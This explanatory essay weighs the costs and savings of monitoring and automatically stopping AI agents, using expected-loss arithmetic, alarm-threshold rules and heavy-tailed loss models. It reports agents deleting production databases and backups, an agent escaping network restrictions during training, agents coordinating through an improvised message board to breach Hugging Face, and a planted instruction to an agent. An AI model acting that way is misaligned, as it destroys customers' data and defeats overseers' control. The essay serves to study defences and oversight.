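# Do automatic shutdown and monitoring of AI systems pay for themselves when losses can be extreme?

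## What do automatic shutdown and monitoring do, and what does it mean to say that they pay?

A software firm runs AI agents for other businesses. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps by itself, running commands and calling other software. The firm's agents have credentials to change customers' databases, billing records and servers. A separate program monitors the agents and raises an alarm when a series of actions looks wrong. The firm has to decide whether this program may stop an agent immediately or must page an engineer and wait.

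A program that stops agents without asking will sometimes interrupt a legitimate job, and a customer will complain. But if the program asks an engineer first, the agent keeps running until the engineer answers, which takes minutes and sometimes much longer.

The firm is invented, but real companies face the same problem. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses, along with all the backups. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent did this with a single call to the cloud provider. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time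 for a person to respond to an alert. Since one command did all the damage, even an automatic stop would have had to act before that command ran.

### Watching, stopping and the time in between

Unlike testing before release, continuous monitoring checks a system's behaviour throughout its operation, in order to raise an alarm or trigger a stop. It can raise an alarm without stopping anything. AI News described such an arrangement at OpenAI, in which a model rates the severity of each interaction of the company's agents within 30 minutes of its end and alerts security staff, who investigate. OpenAI planned to block actions in real time but was not yet doing so. At PocketOS, a rating half an hour later would have come too late to prevent the damage.

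Automatic shutdown stops an AI system, or part of it, when a set condition holds, without waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor the company built for a model that works alone for hours or days. The monitor covers the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to an outcome nobody would approve. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the work continues.

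The "kill switch" of ServiceNow, a business software company, is manual, so a person has to act before it stops an agent. Fortune (2026) reported a stage demonstration in which a simulated alert revealed a hidden instruction telling an agent to set shipping prices to one dollar, and one press of a button revoked the agent's permissions. A faster button would not shorten the time an alert waits before somebody reads it.

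A false stop is a shutdown triggered when no harmful failure was under way. OpenAI expects some false stops and lets the user resume the session if the monitor fired wrongly. The company made the first version of the monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. A stop can also cause damage. According to an OpenAI status report, a protective circuit breaker paused part of the scheduling of the company's computing capacity. When the breaker was released, a queue of outdated changes ran all at once, which degraded service for about 30 minutes.

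The response delay is the time from the start of a failure to the moment it stops, and detection may account for little of it. On 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report on OpenAI's findings, the monitor flagged the event after about 15 minutes, a human reviewer opened the case three minutes later, and the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. More than two hours of the delay came after the reviewer opened the case. A faster detector could have saved at most about 15 minutes, while a rule that let the monitor halt the run could have saved the roughly two and a quarter hours that followed.

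People also misjudge alarms. On 27 June 2026 a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This one case does not show whether stopping automatically on such alerts pays, because that also depends on how many similar alerts were false alarms.

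Containment means preventing further harm from a failure that has already begun. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) explains that containment requires noticing the failure, acting on it in time, and acting in a way that works. A monitor that notices every failure prevents no loss if it never leads to action in time.

Srivastava, who says that nobody has yet validated his method empirically, also distinguishes failure from harm. In his invented example, a customer-service agent reads a note containing a planted instruction and attempts a refund above its limit, but a separate check on the server refuses the payment, so the agent fails and nobody loses money. Harm can also occur without failure. An agent that follows a bad refund policy exactly harms customers without doing anything that should trigger an alarm.

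### Responses short of full shutdown

The firm has more options than leaving an agent alone or switching everything off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early account of these options, sorts them into five groups. It is written for developers who offer a powerful model over the internet and may discover a danger only after release. The right-hand column applies each group to the firm with the agents.

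| Response | Examples | At the firm with the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block a person or group; keep access only for an approved list | Suspend the one account that strange instructions come from |
| Limit frequency | Cap prompts, calls to other software, or the number of users | Let each agent change at most 50 records an hour |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs; shorten the model's working memory; limit autonomy | Let agents propose deletions but not run them |
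| Restrict uses | Bar high-stakes applications; limit access to tools | Keep agents out of billing |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model from the market; cut the power; destroy it; bar its return until an independent review | Stop every agent for every customer |

A developer can combine these, and can trigger any of them by hand or automatically. O'Brien and colleagues see a case for automatic triggers where failures move fast, as in 2012, when a software fault lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. They point out that nuclear plants and financial markets already use automatic stops. They also want people to be able to act, because a preset threshold can miss a danger nobody foresaw. In one of their scenarios, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers once more than 3 percent of answers are unsatisfactory. Hours later, the security team works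 out what is happening and shuts the model down altogether.

The harm done by a mistaken intervention depends on the response chosen. Wrongly pausing one agent annoys one customer. Withdrawing a model can break products that other companies have built on it, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the interruption could itself kill people. They therefore propose a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. Too many false alarms do harm even when a person makes the final decision, because staff learn to assume that each new alarm is false too. If thresholds are too high, however, nobody may intervene in a real catastrophe.

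Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many applications depend on it. The five responses also have little effect on a model that anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

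### Expected loss and the price of a risk

A safeguard pays if it passes a cost-benefit analysis. The analyst estimates how much the safeguard costs over some period and how much it saves compared with going without it, expresses both in money, and checks which is larger. The savings are uncertain because in most years nothing would have gone wrong anyway, so the analyst uses the expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities.

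Suppose the firm estimates a one in ten chance that an agent will wreck a customer's data in a given year, which would cost $2 million. Its expected loss is $200,000 a year, although it would never lose exactly that amount in a single year. If a monitor with an automatic stop would prevent half of the damage, it would save $100,000 a year on average. The measure would pay for itself if the monitor, the staff behind it and the false stops together cost $60,000 a year, but not if they cost $150,000.

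Some losses are deaths, and to compare these with the cost of monitoring, regulators use the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) defines it as the cost that individuals are willing to bear to reduce risks that could lead to death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life among them is $10 million. This figure reflects what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what any of them would accept in exchange for their life.

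The US government also generally values a statistical life at roughly $10 million. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist whom Gilson (2026) interviewed, infers that avoiding a 1 percent chance of one death is worth $100,000. The US Department of Transportation now uses a higher figure. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for prices and incomes, lists values rising from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. A stop that lowers by one in 10,000 the yearly chance of an accident killing 200 people saves 0.02 lives a year on average, which is worth $200,000 at $10 million per life and $284,000 at the department's 2025 value.

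Srivastava rejects part of this accounting. His method does not price non-monetary harms and add them to financial ones, and it lets no business benefit override a categorical prohibition. This keeps harms that are hard to price, such as a loss of dignity, from being hidden in a total. But a firm with a limited safety budget still puts some price on harm, at least implicitly, each time it turns down a further safeguard.

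A safeguard can lower the expected loss by making a failure less likely or by limiting the harm once a failure has begun. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the first approach to fire-resistant building codes and the second to fire escapes. The software company Replit took both approaches after its agent deleted a user's live database in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It separated its development databases from the live ones, which makes another such deletion less likely, and it improved the rollback system that restores lost data. Automatic shutdown limits the harm once a failure has begun. Monitoring mostly does the same, but it can also help prevent later failures. OpenAI turned failures it had observed during limited internal use into new tests, and improving the model against those tests led to safer behaviour later.

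Each kind of safeguard saves less when the other is already in place, so a stop that pays at a careless firm may not pay at a careful one. If the firm first separates its databases, the chance of a disaster halves to one in twenty and its expected loss falls to $100,000 a year. The stop then saves only $50,000, which is less than its $60,000 cost, so it no longer pays.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides expected harm into three factors: the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its reach. The speed of a shutdown affects reach the most. An agent that corrupts one customer's records every minute will have harmed five customers if it is stopped after five minutes, and 150 if it is stopped after two and a half hours. The PocketOS deletion did not spread in this way, so a stop after the first harmful action would have saved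 nothing.

### When the average incident misleads

The $2 million above stood for every disaster the firm might have. Real incidents differ in size, and if a few of them cause most of the harm, the average of those a firm has experienced can be badly wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 incidents, 999 cost $10,000 each and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $1 million, and the single large incident accounts for 99 percent of the total. A firm that has had 100 incidents has about a nine-in-ten chance of never having had the large one. Its average loss is then $10,000, a hundredth of the true figure, which makes a monitor look like a waste of money. If the firm has had the large one, its average is about $10 million, ten times the true figure, and it will overestimate what a monitor is worth.

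Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when their probability falls so slowly with size that rare, very large ones can dominate the total. A record without large losses is weak evidence that they are unlikely. According to Srivastava, a tester needs 2,995 consecutive trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that failures occur in fewer than one trial in 1,000, and the trials must be independent and resemble real use. Attackers also change their methods, so past rates stop applying.

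Whether a stop pays for itself can then depend on what it does in the one large incident. A stop that halves the damage in all 999 small incidents but fails in the large one saves about $5 million out of $1 billion. A stop that does nothing in the small incidents but has a one-in-ten chance of averting the large one saves $100 million on average. Real stops may follow the first pattern. Srivastava points out that a burst of failures with a common cause can exhaust the capacity to respond, so a monitoring policy can lower the average loss without changing the worst case.

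For what sizes and probabilities of loss are automatic shutdown and continuous monitoring worth their cost? Jones studied the broader question of how much to spend on reducing catastrophic risk from AI by any means, and his work suggests how much such answers can vary. He ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the danger and how well countermeasures work. Optimal spending came to slightly more than 8 percent of GDP, but in about a third of the scenarios it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending did nothing to reduce it.

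## How is the value of monitoring and shutdown calculated?

The calculation starts from what the firm would lose in a year without monitoring or shutdown. This baseline is the number of failures the firm expects, times the chance that a failure causes harm, times the average severity of that harm. Srivastava calculates the same product for a single unit of use, such as a session or request. Multiplying that by the number of units in a year gives the yearly figure.

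Suppose the firm with the agents has grown and now expects two failures a year. Nothing blocks failures before they reach customers, so each one does harm, averaging $5 million. The baseline is then 2 × 1 × $5 million, or $10 million a year. If a separate check on the server blocked four in five failures before they reached anyone, the probability that a failure does harm would fall from 1 to 0.2, and the baseline would fall to $2 million a year.

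### From failures to avoided loss

A monitoring policy, as Srivastava defines it, consists of a rule for detecting failures, a rule for responding to them, the authority to respond, and the time that all this takes. Three probabilities describe how well it works:

- *d* is the probability that the policy detects a failure when one occurs.
- *t* is the probability that somebody or something intervenes in time, given that the policy has detected the failure.
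- *c* is the probability that the intervention contains the failure, given that it came in time.

Multiplying *d*, *t* and *c* gives the share of failures that the policy contains. The three don't have to be independent, because each is conditional on the step before, but the firm has to measure *t* only on detected failures and *c* only on those where it acted in time. Srivastava multiplies the baseline loss by 1 − *dtc* to get the remaining loss, so the avoided loss is the baseline times *dtc*.

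Suppose that *d* is 0.9, *t* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.7 at the firm. The monitor misses one failure in ten. Of the failures it detects, one in five has already done its damage when the stop takes effect. Three in ten timely stops do not work, perhaps because the agent has passed its task to another program that keeps running. Although each probability is fairly high, their product is only 0.504, so the system contains about half of all failures and avoids about $5.0 million of the $10 million.

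This formula gives only the saving, so the costs still have to be subtracted. The monitor costs $1 million a year to run. Each stop costs another $0.2 million in interrupted work, whether or not the failure was real. The $0.2 million is an invented figure, since real costs vary widely between systems. The monitor raises a false alarm on 1 percent of days, which causes 3.65 false stops a year, and it also stops the system for each of the 1.8 real failures it detects.

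| Item | Calculation | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided loss | 10 × 0.504 | 5.04 |
| Running the monitor | | −1.00 |
| False stops | 3.65 × 0.2 | −0.73 |
| Stops for real failures | 1.8 × 0.2 | −0.36 |
| Net saving | | 2.95 |

The two measures therefore avoid about $5.0 million in losses and cost about $2.1 million. The firm would still break even with 18 false stops a year, or one every 20 days, so the result does not depend on the exact false-alarm rate. It is more sensitive to how often the agents fail. With fewer than about three failures every four years, the measures would cost more than they saved.

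Because the three probabilities multiply, neither measure prevents much of the loss without the other. Suppose the firm buys the monitor but leaves every decision to an engineer, who arrives in time for only one detected failure in ten. Then *t* is 0.1, and the avoided loss falls to $0.63 million, less than the cost of the monitor. Now suppose the firm installs the automatic stop but no monitor, and detects failures only through occasional customer complaints, so *d* is 0.1. The avoided loss is then $0.56 million. The automatic stop may still cost less than that, but more than nine-tenths of the loss would remain. The avoided losses in these two cases add up to $1.2 million, compared with $5.0 million when the firm uses both measures.

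The firm can use the same arithmetic to decide where to spend more. Raising detection by ten percentage points would save another $0.56 million a year, but the same increase in containment would save $0.72 million, because containment is the weakest of the three. Safety teams that measure only how many failures their monitor catches will tend to improve detection, which is already high.

A second monitor can also raise *d*, but its value depends on how often both monitors miss the same failures, which the firm may not know. If the existing monitor misses 10 percent of failures and the new one misses 20 percent, both would miss only 2 percent if their errors were independent, and the extra detection would save about $0.45 million a year. But two monitors built on the same model may well miss the same failures. Unless tests have shown independence, Srivastava recommends using the widest possible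 range for the share that both miss, which here is 0 to 10 percent. At 10 percent, the second monitor would catch no additional failures but would still add false alarms.

When the baseline is uncertain, losses with and without the policy need to be compared under the same baseline assumptions. In an invented example with 100,000 sessions, Srivastava varies the failure rate, the chance of harm and the severity, and assumes that a policy contains between 25.2 and 57.6 percent of failures. The avoided loss then lies between 252 and 6,912 currency units. An analyst who instead calculates separate ranges for the loss with and without the policy, then subtracts one from the other, gets anything from −7,976 to 11,576. The negative numbers are an artefact of comparing a low-risk case without the policy to a high-risk case with it, even though installing a monitor does not change which case the firm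 is in.

### Assumptions behind the avoided loss

Multiplying by 1 − *dtc* is a modelling choice, and Srivastava lists five conditions under which it is correct:

1. The policy changes neither how often failures occur nor how severe the harm is when harm occurs.
2. Contained failures do no harm.
3. Failures that the policy does not contain are as likely to cause harm as they were without the policy.
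4. The estimates of *d*, *t* and *c* come from the same failures and operating conditions as the estimate of harm, and the baseline includes no detection or containment of its own.
5. Containment comes before harm.

Most importantly, this list implies that the failures the firm contains and those it misses must be equally harmful on average, which nothing guarantees. The $5 million average could come from failures that are all alike, or from a mixture in which nine out of ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $41 million. Suppose the system contains 56 percent of the small failures in that mixture and none of the large ones. It still contains 50.4 percent of all failures, but it avoids only $1.0 million in losses a year and no longer pays for itself. If it instead contains every large failure and about 45 percent of the small ones, the share is again 50.4 percent, but the avoided loss is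 $9.0 million a year.

So the same test results are compatible with a ninefold difference in value. Srivastava notes that the formula understates the remaining harm if detection mostly catches harmless failures, and overstates it if detection mostly catches harmful ones. A firm that can estimate the size of its failures should weight them by loss when it measures *d*, *t* and *c*, so that a missed $41 million failure counts 41 times as much as a missed $1 million one. Whether real monitors tend to miss the worst failures is an empirical question, and the answer matters more when severity varies more.

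The condition about severity fails in one of Srivastava's hypothetical comparisons. Adding a limit check cuts the chance that a failure leads to harm from 80 percent to 1 percent, but the average harm rises from 60 to 70 units because the harms that still get through are the larger ones. The formula therefore gives the check too much credit. It can also give a policy too little credit, because a stop that comes too late to prevent harm may still cut it short.

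Few shutdowns happen before any harm is done. If a contained failure still does a tenth of its usual damage, the firm's saving drops from $5.0 million to $4.5 million, which makes little difference. But in a failure like the PocketOS deletion, it would be wrong to count a shutdown after the deletion as containment.

A more common mistake is to use the firm's past losses as the baseline, because engineers and customers were already catching some failures when those losses occurred. Suppose they had been containing three failures in ten, and the rest caused the $10 million loss. Without any containment, the loss would have been $14.3 million. A new system that contains 50.4 percent would reduce that to $7.1 million, saving the firm $2.9 million compared with today, not $5.0 million. After $2.1 million in costs, the net gain is only about $0.8 million.

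The three probabilities are also hard to measure. Firms can run drills, in which they deliberately cause a failure and see whether the system stops it, but Srivastava calculates that ten successes in ten drills show only that the true success rate is probably above 69 percent. If a firm passed all ten drills for each of the three steps, *dtc* could still be as low as 0.33. Staff who know a drill is coming will also respond faster than they would to a real failure in the middle of the night, so he wants drills run at a realistic workload.

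### When an alarm should trigger a stop

The figures so far are for a firm that stops the agents at every alarm. Whether it should do so depends on four quantities: the probability *p* that the failure is real, the loss *L* from an unchecked failure, the share *s* of that loss that a stop would save, and the cost *C* of stopping.

If the firm lets the agents run, its expected loss is *pL*. If it stops them, it pays *C* for certain, and with probability *p* it also suffers the part of the loss that the stop cannot save, (1 − *s*)*L*. Stopping is cheaper when *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

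*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Let *s* be 0.7, the firm's containment rate for stops that come in time. A stop costs $0.2 million and, if the failure is real, saves 70 percent of a $5 million loss, or $3.5 million. The firm should therefore stop the agents as soon as the probability of a real failure exceeds 5.7 percent. If the loss is $500 million, the threshold falls to 0.057 percent, or about one in 1,750. If the firm also allows for the one stop in five that comes too late, *s* is 0.56 and the threshold for the $5 million loss rises to 7.1 percent.

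These thresholds are far below 50%, so an engineer who waits until a failure is more likely than not will wait much too long, even with only $5 million at stake. The rule sets the thresholds slightly too high, because it counts the full cost of stopping even when the failure is real. A real failure would often have forced the firm to interrupt the service anyway.

A third option is to page an engineer and let the agents run until the engineer decides. Waiting avoids the cost of a false stop but lets a real failure continue. If the engineer always judges correctly, an immediate stop is better when *p* × *L* × (the share of the loss that the delay adds) is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. About one in three of the firm's alarms is right, as the next calculation will show. With $5 million at stake, an immediate stop is then better if the delay would add more than 8 percent of the loss. If the damage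 builds up evenly over two hours, the engineer has about ten minutes to decide, compared with about six seconds when $500 million is at stake.

A response that costs less than a full stop is worth using at a lower probability of harm. *DreamGuard* (2026), a proposed safeguard for AI agents, rates the risk of each action before the agent carries it out. It then lets the action pass, blocks it, or holds it when the evidence is weak or when smaller risks have accumulated over earlier steps. If holding one action costs the firm $2,000 and saves as much as a stop would, it is worth doing once the probability of harm reaches 0.057 percent, even when only $5 million is at stake. A check before execution can also block a single destructive command, which a later stop would come too late to prevent. But the check has to judge every action, including thousands of harmless ones, so even a very low false-alarm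 rate per action can cause frequent interruptions.

### Why rare failures make most alarms false

About 33 percent of the alarms from the firm's monitor are real, even though it detects 90 percent of failures and gives a false alarm on only 1 percent of days. The firm has two failures a year, of which the monitor detects 1.8 on average, while the many days without a failure produce 3.65 false alarms. That makes 1.8 real alarms out of 5.45.

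The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. On any given day the odds of a failure are about 1 to 182. An alarm is 90 times as likely on a day with a failure as on a day without one (0.9 divided by 0.01), so it multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 2. This raises the probability of a failure from half a percent to 33 percent. The probability is no higher because failures are so rare, and it would be lower if they were rarer.

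In the table, the monitor stays the same and only the frequency of failures changes. The last two columns use the thresholds of 5.7 and 0.057 percent.

| Failures | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is right | Stop if the loss is $5 million? | Stop if it is $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two a year | 1.8 | 3.65 | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| One in 5 years | 0.18 | 3.65 | 4.7% | No | Yes |
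| One in 50 years | 0.018 | 3.65 | 0.49% | No | Yes |
| One in 500 years | 0.0018 | 3.65 | 0.049% | No | No |

Two failures a year at $5 million each and one failure in 50 years at $500 million both give an expected loss of $10 million a year, and the monitoring system avoids $5.0 million of it in either case. The system costs slightly less with the rare failure because it hardly ever has to stop the agents for a real one. But with the rare failure, only about one alarm in 200 is right. The firm would stop its agents three or four times a year and find nothing wrong, and it would wait more than 50 years on average for the first alarm that was worth its cost.

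On paper that is a good investment, but few managers would keep the monitor switched on, because everybody at the firm would have seen only false stops and would naturally conclude that it does not work. The share of false alarms is therefore a poor measure of whether a monitor pays for itself. It has to be set against the size of the loss, and the estimate of a loss that nobody at the firm has seen is the least reliable number in the calculation.

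### Updating the estimate during operation

So far *p* has come from long-run averages. A monitor that watches an agent step by step can improve on this by revising its estimate as evidence comes in. But it may check thousands of times, and each check could be wrong. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent a day, the chance of at least one in a year is 97 percent. Several recent methods come with a mathematical guarantee on false alarms, but each defines "false-alarm rate" differently.

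*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit the rate of false alarms per conversation or task. A separate model scores the output for safety at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator takes a sample of past outputs that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe, and calculates the share of safe outputs that would trigger an alarm at each possible threshold. The operator then chooses the highest threshold at which that share, plus a small correction for the size of the sample, stays within the limit. Because of the correction, a limit of 1 percent requires at least 99 safe examples, and with exactly 99, none may trigger an alarm. This version of the method keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average. A more cautious version keeps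 it there with a chosen level of confidence, but misses more failures.

The guarantee holds only if the sample resembles the cases the system handles in use. It also covers only false alarms, and how many failures the monitor catches depends on the quality of the scores. On one set of harmful outputs, a scoring model trained for that task let the monitor catch nearly all of them. On a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, a general-purpose safety filter caught fewer than 80 percent. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the model's own confidence in the words it produces. In tests on mathematics problems with false alarms limited to about 30 percent, this signal caught around half of the wrong solutions, while a dedicated checking model caught more than 90 percent.

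At the firm, a fall in *d* from 0.9 to 0.5 would cost $2.2 million a year, more than twice the price of the whole monitor, so using the free signal would lose more money than it saved. The firm couldn't accept a 30 percent limit on false alarms anyway, because false alarms on 30 percent of days would cost $22 million a year. The method's alarms also came, on average, about halfway through the faulty solutions. That was earlier than the more complicated methods in the comparison, but an agent that does its damage in the first half of a task would already have done it, and that loss would show up in *t*.

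A fixed 1 percent limit on false alarms ignores the cost of a failure. Suppose the firm could raise detection by allowing false alarms on 5 percent of days. The extra false stops would cost $2.9 million a year. With $5 million failures, each additional percentage point of detection is worth $56,000, so the change would lose money even if it brought detection to 100 percent. With two failures a year at $500 million each, a point is worth $5.6 million, and a gain of just over half a point would cover the cost of the extra stops. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a version that limits missed failures instead of false alarms, which is the more natural choice when losses are that large.

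Other methods look for a gradual decline in a system's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, aimed to warn only of harmful changes in the incoming data, and to check continuously without accumulating false alarms. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) extend that approach in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Their monitor tracks the average loss since the start of operation and raises an alarm only when a cautiously low estimate of that average exceeds a cautiously high estimate of the normal level by more than a set tolerance. Because true labels are expensive to obtain, it relies mostly on labels from another model and uses a few true ones to correct that model's errors. The method guarantees a limit on the probability of ever raising a false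 alarm, however long the system operates, and this limit was 25 percent in the main experiments.

That is a much stronger guarantee than 1 percent a day, but it delays the alarm. In a test with a language model that answered questions, Zhang and colleagues switched to harder questions at step 200. The average loss passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. The older method, which uses only true labels, raised the alarm at about step 530. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole past. In this test, the average took 80 steps to cross the limit after 200 normal steps. After 2,000 normal steps, the same deterioration would take about 800 steps to push the average over the limit, so such a monitor reacts more slowly the longer a system has run well.

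The method also requires every loss to lie between 0 and 1, so a firm that measures losses in dollars has to divide them by the largest loss it considers possible. If that is $500 million, a $5 million failure counts as 0.01 and barely moves the average. This kind of monitor suits a customer-service model whose answers slowly get worse, but it would do little against an agent that suddenly wrecks a database.

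Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, argue that such monitors detect when risk has passed a threshold but do not estimate where it comes from. Their framework observes only the AI system's inputs and outputs. It predicts the next interaction, measures how far the actual one differs, and updates its estimates of how much risk comes from the system's data, hardware and model. It then selects an intervention, such as restricting use of the model, by weighing the predicted excess risk against the cost of intervening. This resembles the stopping rule, except that risk is rated on an abstract scale instead of in dollars, so the operator has to decide how much a point of risk is worth.

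Banerjee and Raju prove bounds on false alarms, detection delay and time to containment under conditions they describe as strong. The bound on false alarms applies when the risk estimate follows a bell curve around a stable average. An alarm threshold 2.8 standard deviations above that average then keeps false alarms below 1 percent of checks. A system with occasional bursts of odd but harmless behaviour would trigger more false alarms.

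The bound on detection delay applies only when the danger pushes the risk estimate past the alarm threshold by a margin large enough to outweigh the noise. Small or slow changes have no guaranteed detection time. The proof also assumes that the monitor has an accurate value for the new level of risk from the moment the change happens. In real operation the monitor has to estimate that level, so the bound is better read as a best case than as a forecast for the firm.

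To get the time to containment, Banerjee and Raju add the time needed to bring the risk back down after detection, which depends on interventions working. If a failed intervention can let the risk rise by up to three units, and a successful one lowers it by at least one unit on average, interventions must succeed more than three times out of four for the expected risk to fall. They stress that accurate prediction does not imply such a success rate and that each operator has to establish it separately. The firm therefore needs to run the drills that measure *t* and *c*, whichever monitor it buys.

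## What changes when losses are heavy-tailed?

The value of the firm's monitoring depended on an average severity of $5 million per failure. When losses are heavy-tailed, as in the example with one $1 billion incident in 1,000, the average depends mainly on a few very large losses, and so does the value of a shutdown that keeps them from growing. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that losses from AI agents could be heavy-tailed if little is done to control the largest ones.

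### The Pareto distribution

The usual model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds a size *x* is

*P*(loss > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α

Suppose the smallest loss the model covers, *m*, is $1 million and the tail exponent, α, is 1.5. The chance that an incident costs more than $10 million is then (1/10)^1.5, or 3.2 percent, and the chance that it costs more than $100 million is 0.1 percent. Every tenfold increase in size makes a loss about 32 times rarer, however large it already is. The model doesn't fit small losses well, so *A Practical Guide to the Single Parameter Pareto Distribution* (Philbrick, 1985), written for insurance actuaries, applies it only above a chosen minimum and leaves the small losses to a separate estimate.

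In a thin-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a given loss falls much faster as the loss grows. The simplest example is the exponential distribution, in which each additional million dollars of damage cuts that probability by the same factor. The table compares a heavy-tailed distribution with an exponential one for incidents that cost at least $1 million and average $3 million.

| Chance that an incident exceeds | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Exponential |
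|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 19% | 37% |
| $10 million | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3 billion trillion |
| $1 billion | 1 in 32,000 | practically zero |

The exponential model produces more incidents above $3 million than the heavy-tailed model, but only the heavy-tailed model allows for a billion-dollar loss. A firm with a few dozen incidents on record, all below $10 million, would struggle to tell which model fits its losses.

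### What the exponent decides

Pareto losses become 10^α times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, so the exponent α determines whether the largest losses are rare enough to add little to the average. We can split the average loss into bands by size, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million. When α is 1.5, each band adds about a third as much to the average as the band below it, so the total soon levels off. When α is 1, every band adds the same amount. When α is 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the one below, so the mean is infinite if losses have no upper limit.

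*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) shows how easily an infinite mean can arise. If you divide 1 by a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the result exceeds 10 one time in ten and 1,000 one time in a thousand. It follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, which has an infinite mean.

With an exponent above 2, both the mean and the variance (a measure of how widely losses scatter around the mean) are finite, and four times as many incidents halve the typical error in the average of past losses. With an exponent between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and halving the typical error takes more incidents. It takes eight times as many at an exponent of 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many at 1.1.

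At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite unless there is a loss ceiling, and the average doesn't settle as incidents accumulate. At 0.7, ten times as many incidents typically produce about 27 times the total loss, because each additional incident is another chance of a huge one. Trout and colleagues explain that when a single loss can dwarf all the others, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium, so spreading the risk over many customers no longer protects the insurer.

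### How much of the loss a cap removes

Suppose an automatic shutdown holds each of the firm's incidents to $100 million. What share of the expected loss does it remove?

It is easiest to count in millions, so that *m* is 1. The average loss is the chance that the damage reaches each successive dollar, added up over all the dollars. The first million is certain. Beyond it, the chance of reaching *x* is *x*^(−α), and adding that up from 1 to infinity gives 1/(α − 1). The mean is therefore 1 + 1/(α − 1), which equals α/(α − 1). The damage above some size *u* is the same sum started at *u* instead of 1, and comes to *u*^(1 − α)/(α − 1). Dividing this by the mean gives

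share of expected loss above *u* = *u*^(1 − α) / α

This works only for exponents above 1, since otherwise both quantities are infinite. Actuaries use a closely related measure, the loss elimination ratio, which is the share of expected payments that an insurer saves by adding a deductible. O'Reilly's *The loss elimination ratio and the effect of inflation for ordinary deductibles*, a textbook section, gives the same condition, that the mean must exist. A deductible removes the part of each loss below a threshold and a cap removes the part above it, so the two shares add up to 1.

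The table shows the effect of a $100 million cap at four exponents. The last row assumes no incident can cost more than $1 trillion.

| Exponent | Incidents that pass $100 million | Average loss without the cap | Average loss with the cap | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $2.00 million | $1.99 million | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | $3.0 million | $2.8 million | 6.7% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 158 | $11.0 million | $4.7 million | 57% |
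| 0.7, with a ceiling | 1 in 25 | $208 million | $10.9 million | 95% |

The same shutdown saves $10,000 per incident at an exponent of 2 and $197 million at 0.7. If monitoring and shutdown together cost $1 million per incident, roughly what the firm was paying, they lose money in the first two rows and save several times their cost in the last two.

Halving the number of incidents halves the expected loss at any exponent. At 1.5, the firm would therefore gain far more from preventing half of its incidents than from capping the loss from every incident, and at 0.7 it would gain more from the cap. The two are about equal at an exponent near 1.1. Taleb (2020) makes a similar distinction in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. An ordinary plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, and safety work aims to make such crashes rarer. If a crash could somehow kill everybody who had ever flown,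 he argues, the work should go into limiting the damage.

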